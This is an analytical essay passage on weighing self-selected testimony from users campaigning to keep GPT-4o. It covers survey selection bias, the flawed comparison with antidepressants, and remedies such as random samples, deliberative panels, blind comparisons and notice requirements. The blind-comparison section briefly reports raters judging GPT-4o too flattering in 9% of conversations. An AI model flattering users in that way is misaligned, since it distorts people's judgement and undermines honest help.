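Duchesne and Xu could also run a simple test without OpenAI's help. They had everyone's answers to the first survey when they sent the follow-up, so they could check whether people who had predicted a "catastrophic" loss were more likely to answer the second email than those who had predicted a mild one. If they were twice as likely, *k* for that question would be at least 2, and almost certainly higher among people who never joined the movement.

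Other consultations suggest how large *k* can get. One in four bettors in the British Horseracing Authority's open survey said a bookmaker had checked their finances, compared with 14% in the Gambling Commission's quota sample. This implies a *k* of about 2, or less if racing bettors do face more checks. Testimonials can be much more skewed. In the English vaping trial, 18% of smokers given a vape had quit after a year. If officials received 19 letters from quitters for every one from a vaper who still smoked, *k* would be about 87.

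### Why the comparison with antidepressants fails

The survey's second striking claim is that GPT-4o's benefits are comparable to those of antidepressants or exercise. Duchesne and Xu asked 255 current users with a disability or health condition to rate their lives from memory, on a scale of 1 to 10, both before GPT-4o and during the period of steady access that ended in August 2025. They also asked how much GPT-4o helped with the condition, from 1 to 5. For each extra point of help they reported, people remembered their lives improving by about 0.45 points more.

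How much people said GPT-4o helped them accounts for 8.4% of the variance in their improvement. The paper also gives a figure of 12.1%, but that calculation adds hours of use, age, gender and whether the person lives in the United States, so it doesn't measure GPT-4o's help alone. The paper then compares these figures with drug trials, in which antidepressants beat placebos by about 0.3 standard deviations, equivalent to 2% or 3% of the variance.

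Duchesne and Xu had no placebo group, because everyone in the calculation used GPT-4o. They measured whether people who credited the chatbot more also reported improving more, which could happen even if the chatbot did nothing. Suppose half of the 255 had a good year because of a new job or a better doctor. Many would give some of the credit to the chatbot they talked to every day. Crediting the chatbot would then predict improvement, even though taking GPT-4o away would have changed nobody's year.

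People were also rating the past from memory, in some cases more than a year later and after a dispute with the company. The dispute seems to have affected their answers. Users without any condition reported gaining 3.0 points while access was steady and then losing 3.8 after 7 August. On average, they therefore rated their lives as worse than before they first used GPT-4o, although they were still using it. The switching between models may have upset them that much, but some of the drop probably reflects anger at OpenAI.

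Finally, each person gave both numbers in one sitting. Someone who loves GPT-4o will tend to rate its help highly and remember a large improvement, while someone lukewarm will tend to give middling numbers for both. Ratings from a relative or a therapist, or ratings that users wrote down before the dispute, would have helped.

The paper criticises the research by MIT and OpenAI for not measuring people's wellbeing before they began using AI, and notes that people may use a chatbot more during a crisis. Both criticisms are fair. But a remembered baseline is a weak substitute for a measured one, and a survey without a control group is more vulnerable to this kind of confounding than a randomised trial.

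### What the survey does establish

Much of the survey doesn't depend on percentages or on causes:

- **Disabled people relied on GPT-4o for specific needs.** 236 respondents with a disability or health condition rated its help as significant or essential. They reported their own diagnoses, but it would be strange if most had invented them.
- **They could say which features mattered.** Of 78 autistic users, 87% valued being able to write naturally without "translating" their thoughts, 72% valued its grasp of literal, detailed communication, and 54% valued its predictable patterns. Among people who used voice, 34 said it was essential to how they process information, and 6 had a motor or visual impairment that made text difficult.
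- **Users noticed switching in unexpected places.** Of the 421 current users, 92% had seen it when sharing personal feelings, which fits what OpenAI announced, but 71% had also seen it during creative writing.
- **Switching led some people to hide things.** 77% said they had begun to avoid personal or difficult topics. With a *k* of 50 that would fall to about 6%, but a safety team should still want to know, since the system is meant to help people who bring up such topics.
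- **Many would accept conditions.** In the follow-up, 94% would sign a waiver and 62% would accept unobtrusive safety messages, but only 18% would accept the involvement of a human reviewer.

Engineers could act on the second point now by giving people who need predictable replies a version of a model that doesn't change, whatever share of users they make up.

Comparisons between groups in the survey are also more reliable than the percentages. Among current users, 55% of those with a condition said that worries about switching had kept them from getting necessary support at a critical moment, compared with 35% of the others. If both groups were equally self-selected, a *k* of 10 would cut these figures to about 11% and 5%, but the first group's odds would still be 2.3 times the second's, because *k* cancels out. The paper presents the gap as strong evidence that switching harms disabled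 people disproportionately under US disability law.

This correction is weak because it assumes that *k* was equal for disabled people and everyone else. Duchesne and Xu advertised the questionnaire partly as an "accessibility impacts survey", which may have especially appealed to disabled people with a bad experience to report. If *k* was 20 for them and 10 for everyone else, the corrected figures would be about 6% and 5%, and the gap would almost vanish.

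### A remedy for each bias

Each bias in this kind of evidence has a remedy that suits it, and each remedy has a cost:

| Bias | Main remedy | Cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Self-selection: the people who reply differ from those who don't | Random sample of users | The company holds the list, and many people won't answer |
| Stake: respondents stand to lose something | Deliberative panel of people with no special stake | Takes months, and a slanted briefing can slant the result |
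| Product-shaped judgement: the chatbot influenced what users think of it | Blind comparison | Needs a working copy of the old model, and leaves out shared history |
| Funding: a company paid, prompted or selected the witness | Disclosure questions with examples | Cheap, but depends on honesty and says nothing about people the company didn't select |
| Amplification: a few people or one document seem like many | Usage records, and counting each person once | Raises privacy problems, and the company defines the figures |
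| Missing ex-users | Interviews with people who quit | Former users are hard to trace, and their memories fade |

**Random samples** work best when the regulator has a list to draw from, as the FDA advises for research on patients. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which had received many letters from payday borrowers, began its Making Ends Meet survey in 2019 by drawing people at random from credit bureau records, so selection didn't depend on whether they were angry or at a lender's counter.

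Even when people are invited at random, those who reply may differ from those who don't. Britain's Gambling Commission writes to randomly chosen addresses for its Gambling Survey for Great Britain. The first full year's results, for 2023, suggested that about 2.5% of adults had a gambling problem, several times higher than earlier estimates. Patrick Sturgis, who reviewed the survey for the Commission, warned that gamblers might have been more willing than others to take part. People may also admit more online than they do to an interviewer in person. So even a good sample has its own *k*, though it is far smaller than the *k* for a sample gathered through a hashtag.

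Attached users' help is most valuable in designing such a survey. A working group of 19 disability organisations helped shape the questions in *The AI Quagmire* (2026), a national survey by the American Foundation for the Blind (AFB). Unlike Duchesne and Xu, AFB surveyed AI users with and without disabilities from outside any campaign over one model, and found meaningful benefits and persistent barriers.

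**Deliberative panels** are groups of ordinary people, chosen to resemble the population, who hear evidence from all sides and question witnesses before giving a view. Between 1996 and 1998, eight Texas electricity companies each brought a random sample of customers together for a weekend to discuss where their power should come from. The share willing to pay more for renewable energy rose from 52% to 84%. In 2016 and 2017, Ireland's Citizens' Assembly of 99 members spent five weekends on abortion law, hearing from doctors, lawyers, campaigners on both sides and women with direct experience. The assembly voted 64% in favor of allowing abortion without restriction as to reason, and in a referendum the following year 66% of voters chose to repeal the constitutional ban. The two results were close, but one case can't prove that panels predict what an informed public would think.

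A panel on companion chatbots could hear from an attached user, a bereaved parent, a psychiatrist and an engineer, and then advise on how much risk adults should be free to take. Attached users would be witnesses, though random selection might also put a few on the panel. The panel could not determine whether chatbots relieve insomnia, because that needs a trial. Unlike the lived-experience panels that gambling regulators use, it would not choose members because of what happened to them.

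**Blind comparisons** hide which model wrote a reply. In one, Surge AI, a company that sells human ratings to AI developers, paid 490 people to discuss subjects such as dating and bad days at work with GPT-4o and GPT-5. In 850 conversations, people preferred GPT-4o 48% of the time and GPT-5 43% of the time. Surge AI calls this a clear preference, but a 5-point gap in a sample that size could easily be due to chance. The raters also marked GPT-4o as too flattering in 9% of cases, compared with 2% for GPT-5. These results undermine the claims that users only imagined GPT-4o's appeal and that nobody could be content with GPT-5.

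A blind test on an anonymous developer's website gave a different result. According to VentureBeat's *This website lets you blind test GPT-5 vs GPT-4o* (2025), a slight majority of the people who posted their scores had preferred GPT-5. The developer had told both models to write short, plain replies so that nobody could guess which was which. That instruction removed much of what GPT-4o's admirers liked, and the result includes only people who chose to post their scores.

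Blind votes can also test complaints that a model has got worse. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) uses 1.8 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people choose between two unnamed models. It compares models whose versions never changed, so secret updates can't explain any fall in their ratings, and it attributes the apparent decline to voters' rising standards.

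Outsiders may have missed their chance to test GPT-4o fairly. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* records that OpenAI removed the latest version from its developer service on 17 February 2026, and that the newest fixed version dates from November 2024. A fair test of the model people lost would now need OpenAI's help, and even then it would leave out the months of conversation users had shared with it.

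**Usage records** protect against amplification. The 61,846 #keep4o posts in the same study came from 6,270 accounts, so counting posts overstates the size of the movement about tenfold. In August 2025 Altman wrote that OpenAI would "watch usage" when deciding how long to offer older models (reproduced in Willison, 2025), and the company later justified the retirement with its 0.1% figure. But if that figure counted only the messages that GPT-4o answered, OpenAI's own switching system may have lowered it.

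Outsiders have little to check such figures against. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined seven AI companies that run both a chatbot and a developer service. None disclosed which dated model version its chatbot was using at a given time. OpenAI had the highest total disclosure score of the nine companies in the wider study, so this is a problem with the industry more than with one firm.

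**Interviews with former users** are the least developed remedy. Duchesne and Xu rightly included people who had left. Researchers can also start following people before they leave. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* describes a study by Skjuve and colleagues that followed 25 chatbot users for 12 weeks, a design that lets researchers keep questioning people who stop. Smoking researchers count anyone they lose contact with during a trial as still smoking. Doing the same with chatbots would be too harsh, since people may leave because they are better.

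**Disclosure questions** are the easiest remedy. Duchesne and Xu's statement about themselves is a good model because it lets an official read their statistics with the right amount of suspicion. An official who also wants a number can follow Scotland's drug assessors, who publish what share of a patient group's income comes from drug companies.

### Requests that don't depend on what caused what

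An official can grant some of what attached users ask for without deciding whether a chatbot did them any good. A landlord has to give notice even if nobody can show that the flat improved the tenant's health. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* found 27,560 posts that made a specific demand. About 46% wanted OpenAI to explain its decisions and answer for them, 12% wanted fair notice and help with the transition, and 42% asked for access to GPT-4o. Even if some posts were sorted wrongly, many of the movement's demands don't rest on the antidepressant comparison.

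**Notice** is justified as long as people had arranged their lives or work around a product. Lai describes users who had learned GPT-4o's quirks and built working routines around its replies. They need time to rebuild, whether or not those routines were good for them. China already requires notice. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), a provider must warn users before it ends a companion service, or promptly publish a notice if it can't. Fines for most serious breaches run from about $1,500 to $15,000, which is very little for a company the size of Alibaba.

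**Data export** needs even less. The petition *Open Source GPT-4o* complained that OpenAI's export tools were "failing en masse" when the model retired, and OpenAI's logs would show whether they were. Users may also need protection for the data they leave behind. The maker of Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, leaving it unclear what would happen to millions of private conversations, as KQED's *Your Chatbot Just Went Bankrupt. What Happens Now to Your User Data?* (2026) reported. Forty attorneys general want any buyer to honour users' choices to opt out, according to *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats* (Rijo, 2026), and they did not first have to agree on whether the conversations had helped anyone.

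Disclosing changes would address the complaint about switching. Abraham and Bucknall propose that companies log and publish changes to the parts around a model, such as the rules that send a message to a different model. That would suit both people who love the old model and those who are glad to see it go.

American legislators have mostly overlooked these requests. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) lists the themes the laws share: telling users they are talking to an AI, protecting minors, responding to crises, and banning false claims to be a licensed professional. These themes don't include notice of retirement or data export.

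Other requests depend on the disputed evidence. In the survey, 90% of current users wanted a binding commitment to keep GPT-4o permanently. To force a company to do that, a state would need good evidence that the benefits outweighed the harms, including the model's weaker handling of people in crisis. The #Keep4o Community's proposal for a paid add-on with a daily limit is easier to grant, because OpenAI could offer it voluntarily and users would cover some of the cost. According to the case file, Anthropic kept an older model, Claude Opus 3, available to paying subscribers.

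### Correcting twice for one bias

An official would be wrong to discount testimony for each of these biases in turn until it has no weight, because several of them can be the same error under different names.

The absence of former users is part of self-selection, so an official who adds them to the sample should reduce *k* to avoid correcting for their absence twice. Suppose she believes that *k* is 10 for the claim about replacements. The exact count is 208 people without a replacement and 12 with one, or odds of about 17 to 1. Dividing the odds by 10 gives a corrected share of 63%. She then adds the 47 former accessibility users, 16 of whom had found an alternative. This lowers the odds to about 8.5 to 1, roughly the same effect as dividing by 2, so she should now divide by 5. If she divides by 10 again, she gets 46%, which is too low on her own assumptions.

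She could also correct for exaggeration twice. If she estimated *k* by comparing the survey with a random sample, she has already removed any tendency of campaigners to answer more strongly than other users, and taking off a bit more because the respondents are attached would repeat that correction.

Some corrections should be applied together. Dividing by *k* adjusts for who replied, and the likelihood ratio adjusts for the possibility that they are wrong. A claim such as "GPT-4o cured my insomnia" may need both, because the writers are unrepresentative and may also be wrong about the cause. "I could not find a replacement" mostly needs division by *k*. "OpenAI gave fifteen days' notice" needs neither, because the dates are public.
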